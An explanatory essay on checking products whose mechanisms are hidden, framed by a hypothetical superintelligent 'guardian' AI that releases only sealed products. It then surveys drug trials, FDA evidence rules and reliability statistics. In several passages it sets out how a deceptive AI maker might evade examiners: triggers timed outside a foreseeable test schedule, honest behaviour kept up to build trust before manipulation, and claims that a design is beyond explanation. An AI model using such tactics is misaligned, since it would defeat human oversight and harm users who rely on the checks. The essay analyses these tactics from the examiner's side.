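# Checking the safety and effectiveness of technologies whose workings are hidden

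## What it means to check a product whose workings are hidden

People often have to judge a product without knowing how it works. Regulators have approved drugs before anyone had found their mechanism, the chain of causes by which a product produces its effect. Armies and telephone companies buy chips from foreign factories whose work they cannot observe. The examiner, meaning whoever must judge such a product, cannot reason from the design to the result and must instead rely on how the product behaves in trials, what turns up when somebody opens it, what the maker is prepared to prove about it, and what happens to its first users. The maker may be a company, a state or, in some discussions of the future, an AI.

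The problem is hardest with a hypothetical AI, here called a guardian, that is far more capable than people. It would take over research too hazardous for people to do, keep its findings secret, and release only finished products, such as vaccines, solar panels, and batteries. The secrecy would have a reason, since the physics behind a better battery might also help someone build a better bomb. But everyone else would have products whose design they couldn't decipher, from the only maker able to produce them.

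### Where the guardian comes from

The guardian is a composite scenario. None of the works it draws on sets out the whole arrangement, though several set out a part.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel worried that advancing technology lets small groups do more and more damage with less money and skill. He proposed a machine about as much smarter than people as people are than apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, which would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Its built-in goals include helping to abolish disease and scarcity and preventing any technology that would threaten its other goals. Those two goals cover most of what a guardian would do. Goertzel's list of goals doesn't specify whether the machine would publish its designs, or how people would check what it supplied. The closest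 item is a strong inhibition against acts that most people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand. If the designs were secret, that safeguard would depend on the AI's own forecast of how people would react to facts they never see.

No one can assume that the machine's goals are good, either. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a safe nanny AI would require solving most or all of the problems involved in making a fully friendly AI.

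In Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man*, an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a secret team called the Omegas that builds an AI named Prometheus and makes money from its inventions. The Omegas keep most of the software Prometheus writes off the market because they have "no way of fully understanding what it would do" on a computer with an internet connection. They make an exception for small programs that do jobs such as transcribing audio. Each runs inside a simulated computer that takes in one audio file and outputs one text document, and the Omegas wipe its memory after every job.

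Physical inventions get no such treatment. Companies that the Omegas secretly control launch a battery that stores twice the energy of a laptop battery in half the mass and charges in under a minute, and a solar panel with twice the efficiency of its best rivals. They also take a cancer drug into clinical trials, but Tegmark mentions no outside examination of the battery. His story still differs from the guardian scenario in that people, rather than the AI, decide what to withhold, and human engineers learn the new physics from research reports that Prometheus writes.

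The assumption that outsiders cannot see how a technology works comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) asked how people could safely use superintelligent systems whose content and mechanisms are "effectively opaque". He meant the AI systems themselves. Their products need not be opaque, since the engineering system he sketches in an appendix tests its candidate designs in simulation and then explains them to its users. To address the opacity of the AI systems, he proposes controlling what goes into them, by training narrow specialists on audited material and restarting them from a fixed state so that they carry nothing over from one task to the next.

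Drexler's later *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI research as a large collection of bounded services with no single mind in charge, and argues that opaque algorithms are compatible with "functional transparency and control". If AI develops that way, an examiner could use one system to check what another has made. Much of the difficulty in the guardian scenario comes from assuming a single maker without peers.

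The nearest precedent for the division of labour is a 1946 plan for atomic energy, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote it for a committee chaired by Undersecretary of State Dean Acheson. The report proposed an international agency that would carry out every intrinsically dangerous nuclear operation and license nations to do the safe ones. The agency would mine the uranium, run the production plants and study atomic explosives. It would then lease out "denatured" uranium and plutonium, which are hard to turn into bombs.

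The consultants wanted the agency to know more than anyone else so that it could tell where the danger began, but they did not want it to be a guardian with a total monopoly. They warned in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that such a monopoly might have drawbacks so great that no international scheme would be realistic, and they wanted the agency to encourage research in universities and companies. Their plan therefore leaves many people outside the agency who understand the physics and can argue with it.

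### Unknown, withheld, or too hard to follow

A mechanism can be hidden because nobody knows it. Drugs are the familiar example. Trained neural networks, which are programs that get their abilities from data instead of written rules, are another. Drexler pointed out that engineers can specify such a system compactly and train it on gigabytes of data, but the result is megabytes of numbers that they cannot read. No insider knows how these products work, so an examiner need not worry that somebody is lying about the mechanism, although somebody may well be lying about the test results.

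In other cases the maker knows how the product works but keeps it secret. The American government kept the technical facts about denaturing secret in 1946, and the public misunderstood both what the process was and how much safety it gave. Twelve scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, had to issue a clarification, which appears in the Department of State's press notice on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They explained that denaturing means mixing nuclear material with an isotope, a variant of the same element, that ordinary chemistry cannot separate out. Undoing it takes a plant like the wartime separation works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. A country would probably need one to three years to build such a plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had a plant ready.

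The safety of the leased material depended on what else its holder owned. An examiner who had only the material could not have discovered this, even with an excellent laboratory.

The remaining possibility is that the maker is willing to explain how the product works but the examiners cannot follow the explanation. Chiang (2000), in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a short story in the journal *Nature*, imagined human scientists living alongside "metahumans" whose science is too advanced for them to fully understand. The metahumans publish their research, but the translations are cryptic. In *The Evolution of Human Science* (2014), an excerpt under the story's other title, some researchers interpret the publications while others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physical principles behind them. Experiments have confirmed one interpretation of decade-old papers on genetics. The story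 is fiction, but the method is sound. People who cannot follow a whole explanation can still draw predictions from parts of it and test them.

People disagree about how far such checking can go. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people could not check any AI output powerful enough to save the world. A battery is easier to check than such an output, and most of the products in the guardian scenario are more like batteries.

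From outside, the three situations can look the same. If a guardian gives no account of its battery, the account may be dangerous to publish or too long for any person to follow, and the examiner has only the guardian's word for which. "You would not understand" is also a convenient claim for a dishonest maker. Prometheus gets its engineers to master unfamiliar physics partly by prioritizing tools that people can quickly understand. That example is fictional, so it doesn't prove what is possible, but it suggests that before accepting that a product is beyond explanation, the examiner can easily ask for a version that is simpler to explain, even if it performs somewhat worse.

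### Four questions about a sealed battery

Suppose a guardian delivers a crate of Tegmark's batteries. Each is a sealed case with two terminals, labeled as having twice the energy of a laptop battery, half the mass and a full charge in one minute. The examiner must find out whether the battery works, whether it causes accidental harm, whether it was designed to do anything else, and what can be inferred about the maker from the answers.

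Whether the battery works is the easiest question to settle, because the label specifies what to measure. A black-box test, which uses only what goes into a product and what comes out, is enough. A typical laptop battery holds roughly 60 watt-hours and weighs roughly 300 grams, so the new one must hold 120 watt-hours, weigh 150 grams and, to charge in a minute, draw 7.2 kilowatts, about as much as three electric kettles. A tester can check all three with a scale, a strong power supply and a meter.

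Known physics also helps when the mechanism is unknown. If a twentieth of the energy turned to heat inside the case during charging, those 6 watt-hours would be enough to warm 150 grams of ordinary battery material by more than 140 degrees Celsius. Either the battery wastes much less than that or it gets dangerously hot, and a tester can find out which with a thermometer.

Not knowing how a battery works makes accidental harm harder to check for than the claims on the label, because the label does not list the ways the battery might fail. One in a thousand might burst, or the seal might leak after five years in a warm room. Engineers know the chemistry of a lithium battery, so they know to try overcharging, crushing and heating it. An examiner can run the same tests on a battery with an unknown chemistry, but has no particular reason to think that they are the ones that matter.

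A product may also have hidden functions, things it was deliberately built to do that its users were not told about. The battery might contain a component that infers what the owner is doing from the laptop's power use, or one that makes the battery catch fire on command. A hidden function can stay inactive until a trigger switches it on, such as the 500th charge, a certain date, or a particular pattern of pulses at the terminals. Chip engineers call a hidden function in a chip a hardware Trojan. One of their main ways of finding one is to compare the chip with a trusted or "golden" reference, a design or specimen known to be free of Trojans.

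The examiner has no trusted reference to compare the guardian's battery with. The examiner can open two batteries from the same crate and find them identical, but both could contain the same extra part. A battery that passes the examination and later burns on command is a false negative, a harmful product that a check has passed as safe.

If every battery in the crate passes its tests, that is some evidence that the maker has good intentions, but a patient maker with bad intentions might also ship good batteries for years. In Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, a fictional team called the Omegas runs honest news channels for a year or more, building trust, before using them to steer public opinion.

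### Why a flaw and a plan need different checks

Suppose one battery in a thousand has a manufacturing flaw that makes it burst on its first charge. An examiner who charges 300 batteries has about a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one burst, and one who charges 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance. Testing more batteries works because being tested doesn't affect whether a flawed battery bursts. If the examiner picks batteries at random and treats them as customers will, they will burst about as often in the laboratory as in use.

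Now suppose the guardian designed every battery in the crate to catch fire at its 500th charge. The examiner charges 3,000 batteries 300 times each, 900,000 charges in all, and sees no fires. Testing another 3,000 on the same schedule would add no information about this danger. A maker who knows or can guess the schedule can set the trigger outside it, so whether the maker could foresee the schedule matters much more than how many charges the test includes.

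A published standard that every laboratory repeats in the same way makes results comparable, but it also lets makers learn in advance how their products will be tested. When a maker might design for the test, the examiner does better to take specimens from shops instead of accepting the maker's samples, vary the conditions at random, keep some of them secret, and cut some of the batteries open.

A guardian would presumably guess better than any human maker. Goertzel compared his nanny, as it watched for dangerous inventions, to a friendly and highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. Humans checking a guardian's products would be like the chimps inspecting that person's work.

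One way to narrow that gap is to limit what the product may contain. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) argued that its plan would make inspection easier by outlawing all national uranium mines, whatever their purpose, because a forbidden operation is far easier to spot than the abuse of a lawful one. For the battery, the equivalent rule would ban chips and radios from the case. An examiner who found either could reject the battery without working out what the part was for. The simulated computer that Tegmark's Omegas use for transcription similarly limits what the program can reach, without anyone having to understand the program.

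Rules like this work only if the product can do without the forbidden parts. Present-day laptop batteries contain a chip to prevent overcharging, and if the guardian's battery needs one too, the examiner must again judge whether a legitimate part also does something else. The Omegas sold no computer games for the same reason, since games need the whole machine to run. A drug is an even harder case because it has to circulate through the body to work.

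## Testing whether a product works without knowing how

A meter can check the claims on a battery's label. The claim on a drug's label is that people who take it will do better than they would have without it. No instrument can measure that in a single patient, who cannot both take the drug and not take it. Doctors test such claims with randomized controlled trials, which work equally well whether or not anyone understands the drug.

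### How a trial does without a mechanism

Suppose a maker supplies a pill for an infection, and 200 of the 500 patients who take it recover within a week. That result alone is weak evidence that the pill works. Some of those patients would have recovered anyway, some feel better because they expect to, and doctors who hope the pill works may record doubtful cases as recoveries.

An examiner testing a new pill gives it to 500 patients and gives another 500 a placebo, a pill that looks identical but has no active ingredient, then follows both groups over the same weeks. Suppose 150 of the placebo patients recover. This control group shows roughly how many people recover without the drug, but only if the two groups were alike at the start. Doctors who chose which patients got the new pill might pick the strongest ones, or the most desperate. The examiner therefore assigns the pills by lottery.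 Nothing about a patient can affect the draw, including things no one has thought to measure, such as an undiscovered gene. The examiner also hides the result of the draw from the patients and from the doctors who assess them, a precaution called blinding, so that hope and extra attention are the same in both groups.

In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright stress that a lottery does not guarantee matching groups in any one trial. By chance, more of the patients who were going to recover anyway might land in the group that got the new pill. But the examiner can calculate how likely that is. If the new pill does nothing, the same 350 people would have recovered whichever pill they took, and the lottery only divided them into two groups. Fewer than one such lottery in a thousand would put 200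 or more of them in the group with the new pill.

This calculation depends only on the odds of the lottery, which the examiner knows from having run it, so a maker who knows far more chemistry than the examiner has no advantage. The argument would hold for a guardian's drug as well as for a company's, provided the examiner runs the lottery and keeps it secret. Drug companies usually organize the trials of their own drugs and send the results to the regulator, which would be a poor arrangement if nobody had reason to trust the maker.

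A trial can still give a misleading result. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a trial in which a drug has a noticeable effect that reveals who is taking it. If the trial measures how far patients can walk in six minutes, those who know they have the real drug may try harder. The draft also warns that when a trial finds a new drug no worse than an existing one, both drugs may have worked or neither may have.

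The choice of what to measure matters even more when the mechanism is unknown. Trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood count that stands in for what patients care about because researchers expect the two to move together. That expectation failed in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose results Echt and colleagues published in 1991. Heart attack survivors who have many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress such beats. But 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. An examiner who doesn't know how a drug works has little basis for trusting a surrogate, and should count deaths, recoveries or whatever other outcomes the manufacturer claims the drug improves.

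### What American law requires

Section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 355(d)) requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. The evidence must consist of "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug "will have the effect it purports or is represented to have" under the conditions on its label. Under FDA's regulation, 21 CFR 314.126, such an investigation must separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. The regulation lists the features that do this, including a suitable control, a method of assigning patients that limits bias, blinding and a reliable measure of response.

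Neither text requires anyone to know the drug's mechanism. The standard for effectiveness concerns only what the drug does. To approve a drug, FDA must also find that it is safe for its intended use and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

### How many drugs lack a known mechanism

Chemists often describe a drug's mechanism by naming its target, the molecule in the body or in a germ that the drug binds to and acts through. *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes*, published in *PNAS* in 2012, cited estimates that 7 percent of approved drugs had no known primary target and up to 18 percent had no well-defined mechanism. The researchers used software to predict the missing targets and found most of them already reported in the scientific literature, although the common databases did not list them. This left only 13 FDA-approved drugs without a known target and reduced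 the number worldwide from 352 (25 percent) to 44 (4 percent).

Four years later, Santos, Ursu and colleagues published a larger count in *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (2016). They reviewed prescribing information and research papers for 1,669 drugs, nearly all FDA-approved, as of June 2015, and gave a drug no target if the literature was inconclusive. They report targets for 1,578 drugs, which leaves about 5 percent without one, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same drugs.

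These counts probably overstate how much people understand. The 2012 recount counted targets, so it doesn't show that the 18 percent without a well-defined mechanism shrank as much. Even when researchers know that a molecule is involved, they may not know why the patient gets better. Antipsychotic drugs, for example, bind strongly to many receptors in the brain. Santos and colleagues list only a dopamine receptor and a serotonin receptor as the drugs' targets, because nobody has shown that the others contribute to the benefit.

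In 2009, for example, FDA approved dronedarone without knowing how it worked. The drug treats atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers of the heart beat chaotically. As Santos and colleagues describe, its label states that its mechanism is "unknown" and that it has properties of all four standard classes of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Those classes block sodium channels, adrenaline receptors, potassium channels and calcium channels, respectively, and dronedarone seems to do some of each.

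Specialists have listed different targets for the heart drug dronedarone. One published list included a potassium channel and two adrenaline receptors, while one database listed only a different potassium channel. Another database listed 18 proteins and marked the role of every one as unknown. Later experiments suggested that dronedarone slows the heart by blocking yet another channel, but years after that result appeared, none of the databases had added that channel.

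The evidence that dronedarone helps some patients was strong. In the ATHENA trial, which Hohnloser and colleagues published in 2009, 4,628 patients took either dronedarone or a placebo. Over an average of about 21 months, 39 percent of the placebo group and 32 percent of the dronedarone group died or went into hospital for a cardiovascular problem. A difference that large in a trial that size is very unlikely to be due to chance, whichever database was right about the target.

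### FDA's move to a single trial

For decades the FDA generally expected two successful trials. Since 1997 the law has also allowed it to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and in February 2026 two of its leaders announced that this would become the normal requirement. They were Martin Makary, then the commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran the center responsible for vaccines and gene therapies. Both have since left. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) argued that two trials made sense when biological understanding was more limited. They wrote that drug developers now work out precisely how a product acts, and that this knowledge, along with animal studies, data from similar drugs and other evidence, can replace a second trial. They estimated that one such trial costs 30 to 150 million dollars.

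Their main example is imatinib, a leukemia drug. FDA approved it in 2001 on the basis of blood counts, a surrogate endpoint, and deaths later fell sharply enough to show in national cancer statistics. Imatinib shows how effective a drug with an understood mechanism can be, but it is not a typical case because it is one of the most successful cancer drugs ever made. The heart drugs in the 1991 trial also had a plausible mechanism and a good surrogate result.

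Prasad and Makary kept an exception that lets FDA require more trials if a treatment has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action". A guardian's drug would presumably fall under it.

Under the draft guidance that followed in June, a company can combine one sound trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which FDA expects to come mostly from good trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs. Whether a disease or drug is similar enough depends partly on the mechanism. Without such evidence, the single trial must be "highly persuasive", with a large and clinically important result that holds up across different measures and groups of patients. Early studies of the drug can then serve as the confirmation. In *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter interprets the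 draft as making one trial the new default and thinks it may shift the burden onto FDA to justify asking for a second.

The draft is more cautious about mechanisms than the February article. Direct evidence of how a drug works may count as confirmation as part of regulatory flexibility, which depends on factors such as how severe or rare the disease is and whether another treatment exists. Scientists must understand the disease well, and the drug must clearly act on its main cause. The draft's example is a drug that corrects the single gene or enzyme defect that causes a disease.

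FDA goes furthest in this direction for treatments designed for a handful of patients. BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals* recounts that in November 2025 Makary and Prasad proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway, citing Baby KJ, a child with a very rare genetic disorder who received a gene-editing treatment made only for him. Because a single patient can't be randomized, the proposal would accept other evidence, which Arnold & Porter summarize: a well-understood disease, a treatment that acts on the underlying abnormality, proof that it did so in the patient, records of how the disease usually develops, and improvement in the patient. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a notice announcing a draft guidance on the idea, covers gene editing and RNA-based treatments in particular.

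Another draft, from October 27, 2026, covers gene-editing products that come in several versions for different mutations. According to Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development, Issues Draft Guidance* (2026), a maker could usually add a new version after approval on laboratory data alone if the version fell within agreed limits and scientists understood how laboratory results predict what happens in patients. Otherwise FDA would expect clinical data.

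None of these three drafts was final by the autumn of 2026, and FDA marks the June guidance and the plausible mechanism guidance "not for implementation". The underlying law hasn't changed either.

Much of the criticism has concerned how FDA made the decision. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, who asked what data supported the change and whether FDA had consulted anyone outside the agency. Richard Pazdur, the longtime head of FDA's cancer center, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the change and how FDA announced it were among his reasons for leaving. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, thought the reasoning was sound but too brief, and pointed out that more than half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supporting evidence. Pitts also worried that other countries might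 lower their own standards in response.

### How often a positive trial is wrong

Whether one trial is enough depends on how likely the drug was to work before anyone tested it, which statisticians call the prior probability. This probability can't be determined from the trial itself.

The FDA's usual threshold, a one-sided error rate of 0.025, means that 2.5 percent of useless drugs will pass a trial by chance. Suppose the trial also has a power of 0.9, meaning that it detects 90 percent of the drugs that work. If 500 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, 450 of those will pass, along with about 12 of the 500 useless ones, so about 97 percent of the passing drugs work. With the same trials, if only 50 of the 1,000 work, 45 of those will pass, along with about 24 of the 950 useless ones, so only about 65 percent of the passing drugs work.

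In general, if π is the prior probability, the chance that a drug which passes really works is

0.9π / (0.9π + 0.025(1 − π)).

For two independent trials, 0.81 replaces 0.9 and 0.000625 replaces 0.025, since the drug must pass twice.

| Share of candidates that work | Chance that a drug works after one positive trial | After two positive trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 97 percent | 99.9 percent |
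| 20 percent | 90 percent | 99.7 percent |
| 5 percent | 65 percent | 99 percent |
| 1 percent | 27 percent | 93 percent |

Prasad and Makary make the same calculation for inert substances. Requiring two trials instead of one cuts the false positives from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, because a useless drug "must be lucky twice". They think this matters less now because developers rarely test inert substances, so a drug is more likely to work before any trial begins. That may be right for a drug that hits a well-understood target. But FDA's draft accepts that this prior probability is low when scientists don't understand the disease or the drug's mechanism well, and that a single trial at the 0.025 threshold may then let through too many useless drugs.

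Instead of two ordinary trials, a company can run one trial with a threshold of 0.000625, which gives the same protection against luck. The single trial needs a little less than twice as many patients as one ordinary trial, and it misses fewer good drugs than two trials do because each drug has to pass only once. Califf said that the large heart trials he had worked on essentially met the statistical standard of two trials. A second trial can add protection against mistakes in the design. But if patients can tell which pill they have, repeating the same trial will repeat the error, and multiplying the two error rates gives a figure that is far too low. FDA's draft therefore prefers a second trial that differs from the first, for instance one in sicker patients or with a different measure of success.

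The prior probability that an ordinary drug works comes from biology. An examiner with a guardian's sealed product has only the guardian's assurance that it is good, which the trial was meant to make unnecessary. Most of the confirmatory evidence on FDA's list also requires knowing something about how the drug acts, as when a drug is said to belong to a well-tested class. A second trial is still useful, as are records of how the disease develops without treatment, since those don't depend on the maker.

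An examiner can also raise the prior by testing, without having to trust the maker. Starting from 5 percent, one positive trial raises the probability to 65 percent. That becomes the prior for the next trial, and a second positive result raises it to 99 percent.

Such trials would be small and cheap if the product were as good as a guardian's inventions are supposed to be. The infection pill, which raised recovery from 30 to 40 percent, needs a trial with about 475 patients in each group to reach a power of 0.9. A pill that raised recovery to 80 percent would need only about 20. Even if the examiner lowered the accepted chance of passing a useless drug from one in forty to one in a million, the trial would need only about 70 per group. At that threshold, 99.9 percent of the drugs that passed would work, even if only one candidate in a thousand did. Not knowing the mechanism is therefore little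 reason to remain uncertain about whether a revolutionary drug works. It is a bigger problem for drugs with modest benefits, because their trials are large, expensive and easier to bias.

### What knowing the mechanism adds

Some philosophers think a trial needs more support than this. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a cause in medicine normally requires evidence of a mechanism as well as evidence that the outcome changes with the supposed cause. A correlation can have many explanations, and a known mechanism helps rule out the wrong ones.

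In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths among the mothers fell from about 11 percent in 1846 to under 2 percent in 1848, but many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because he could not convincingly explain, before germ theory, how hands could carry the disease. The story fits Russo and Williamson's view well as a description of how doctors behave. The view is less attractive as advice, because the doctors who insisted on a mechanism were wrong and their patients suffered for it.

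Semmelweis had no randomized control group. A good randomized trial rules out most rival explanations by design, so a positive result is evidence that some mechanism exists, even if nobody can describe it. Such a trial seems to be enough for an examiner to learn whether a drug worked for the people in it.

Deaton and Cartwright point out that a trial estimates the average effect among its own participants, and that applying the result to other people takes knowledge of what the effect depends on. Dronedarone, a heart rhythm drug, shows how dangerous a treatment can be in a different group of patients. In the ANDROMEDA trial, published by Køber and colleagues in 2008, researchers gave it to patients with severe heart failure. They stopped early, after 25 of the 310 patients on dronedarone had died, compared with 12 of the 317 on placebo. After the drug's approval, the PALLAS trial tested it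 in 3,236 patients with permanent atrial fibrillation. The earlier ATHENA trial had mostly involved patients whose fibrillation came and went, or that doctors could still hope to reverse. Connolly and colleagues reported in 2011 that PALLAS also had to stop early, with 21 cardiovascular deaths on dronedarone and 10 on placebo. Researchers had no complete account of the drug's mechanism, which might have predicted these results, so they found out by giving the drug to patients.

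Under FDA's draft, a company can extend an approved drug to children without new effectiveness trials if evidence shows that the disease, the drug's behavior in the body and the response to it are similar enough in children and adults. FDA can also approve a new dose if the drug reaches similar levels in the blood, or if the differences shouldn't matter. Both shortcuts require some understanding of how the drug works. Without that understanding, an examiner would have to run the trial in children or restrict the drug to adults.

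Combinations of drugs are harder to test because there are so many. The 1,669 drugs on the 2016 list form about 1.4 million pairs, and nobody will run a trial of each. Pharmacologists predict most of the dangerous pairs from what they know about how the body handles each drug. For example, how dronedarone works on the heart is unclear, but researchers know which liver enzyme breaks it down. The antifungal drug ketoconazole blocks that enzyme and raises the body's exposure to dronedarone about seventeenfold, so the label forbids taking them together. Without a guardian's cooperation, laboratories can find out which enzymes break down its drug by mixing the drug with liver enzymes and measuring how much is left.

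In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London argues against the view that doctors should avoid AI systems that cannot explain their recommendations, even if such systems are more accurate. He notes that doctors already use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies people's moods. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, and a good explanation can persuade doctors to use a treatment that a trial would have shown to be useless. London therefore thinks it more important to check a system's accuracy in the task doctors will use it for than to demand an explanation.

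The 1991 heart trial supports London's argument, since doctors had a sensible explanation for using the drugs and the drugs killed people. But the argument covers only the task and the patients that somebody has tested. If a guardian can't or won't explain its drug, the examiner can still show that it works, but must then either limit its use to people like those in the trials or pay for trials in everyone who might take it, including the old, the pregnant and people on several other medicines. The easiest way to test these groups would be to enroll them from the start, and the FDA, in its draft, already asks companies to choose participants who resemble the drug's future users. The FDA also warns that a trial large enough to prove a benefit may be too small or too short to show that the drug is safe.

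## Estimating the risk of accidental harm before release

The infection pill needed about 475 patients in each group to show that it worked. If the pill also had an unknown side effect that killed one user in 1,000, there would be a 62 percent chance that none of the 475 people taking it in the trial would die from the side effect. If 100 million people later took the pill, about 100,000 would die from it.

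### How much harm a clean trial can hide

An examiner who sees no deaths can't conclude that there will never be any, but can calculate how deadly the product could be. If it kills each user with probability p, and one user's death has no bearing on another's, the chance that n users all survive is (1 − p)^n. The examiner looks for the value of p at which so much luck becomes implausible. The usual cutoff is 5 percent:

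(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

At any higher death rate, more than 95 percent of such trials would have had at least one death. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made it widely known to doctors in 1983 with the article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Surgeons often report that an operation has had no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges them to remember the rule when they do, and gives it for groups of more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives 10 percent, close to the exact answer of 9.5 percent.

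If 30,000 people take a product and nobody dies of it, the death rate could still be as high as one in 10,000. If all eight billion people in the world then used it, that rate would mean 800,000 deaths. Lowering this upper limit to 800 deaths would take a trial of 30 million people with no deaths from the product.

After the trial, 800,000 is the highest plausible number of deaths, so an examiner should expect fewer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious ceilings like this one can lead to bad decisions. Suppose 300 patients have taken a new drug without a death, while an old drug is known to kill one patient in 200. The ceiling for the new drug is one in 100. An examiner who treated that as its death rate would keep patients on the old drug, although the new one is probably safer.

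The article advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". As with effectiveness, the examiner should start from a prior and update it with the trial's result. For a product nobody understands, the prior has to represent ignorance, and the standard ways of doing that give different estimates. If every death rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely beforehand, the trial of 30,000 people with no deaths implies an expected 267,000 deaths among eight billion users. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives half as many.

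All this assumes that examiners can tell when the product caused a death. The cause is obvious when a battery explodes, but many drugs do harm by making a common illness slightly more common. Suppose one person in 100 would have a heart attack during the trial even without the drug. With 30,000 people on the drug and 30,000 on a placebo, the examiner expects about 300 heart attacks in each group if the drug is harmless, and chance will often make the counts differ by 20 or 30. Even if the counts are equal, the drug could be causing up to about 40 extra heart attacks, or one for every 750 users. If eight billion people took the drug, that rate would mean more than ten million extra heart attacks.

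### Failure rates that no test can reach

Engineers use the same calculation with much stricter targets. Some equipment in civil aircraft must have less than one chance in a billion of failing catastrophically in any hour. The rule of three applies to hours of operation as well as to patients, so showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about three billion hours without such a failure.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 units | Time with 10,000 units |
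|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 125 days | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 34 years | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years | 34 years |

Butler and Finelli of NASA argued against such testing for the software that flies aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the last row of the table. They calculated that testers would wait an average of about 114,000 years to see one failure with ten copies running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that these systems cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

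Repairing the software after each failure and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much either. In one program, removing six bugs had brought the failure rate below one input in 1,000. If the program kept improving at the same pace, it would meet the target failure rate after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would require running it for about 340,000 years. An examiner with a sealed product can't make the repairs anyway.

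In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered testing, repair records, backup systems and good engineering practice. They found that the dependability these could demonstrate, even together, often fell short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. That left three choices: keep the system out of use, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a higher risk, which they regarded as a political decision.

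Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on the argument and thought it still held. Computers had become cheap enough to simulate very long tests, but the examiner then has to trust both the simulator and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each answer was right. Requirements had also become harder to check. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had needed a chance of failure below one in ten million each time it was called on, while the one proposed for a newer design needed one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini added that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. Many readers had assumed they were setting a fixed limit.

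Most products don't need to be this reliable. It would be reasonable to test whether a laptop battery catches fire as often as once in ten million hours, and a guardian could supply the 10,000 units needed. Showing that a product is reliable enough is difficult when a single failure could kill many people, or when everyone uses the product.

### Harm that arrives after the trial

The calculations so far concern harms that happen during the test. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen, because they believed it prevented miscarriage. In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a trial in which 840 women took DES and 806 took a placebo. DES did not prevent miscarriages. The trial did not reveal the worst harm, which appeared in the women's daughters 15 to 20 years later.

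In 1971 Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer described eight young women with a vaginal cancer that doctors had rarely seen in women that young. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them. None of the mothers of 32 healthy young women chosen for comparison had done so. Later that year, the FDA warned doctors against giving DES to pregnant women.

A larger trial in 1953 would not have revealed the cancers, because the daughters were still infants when it ended. Longer follow-up alone might not have revealed them either. Researchers later estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 exposed daughters. The women who took DES in the Chicago trial had roughly 400 daughters, so there was about a 67 percent chance that none of them would ever get the cancer.

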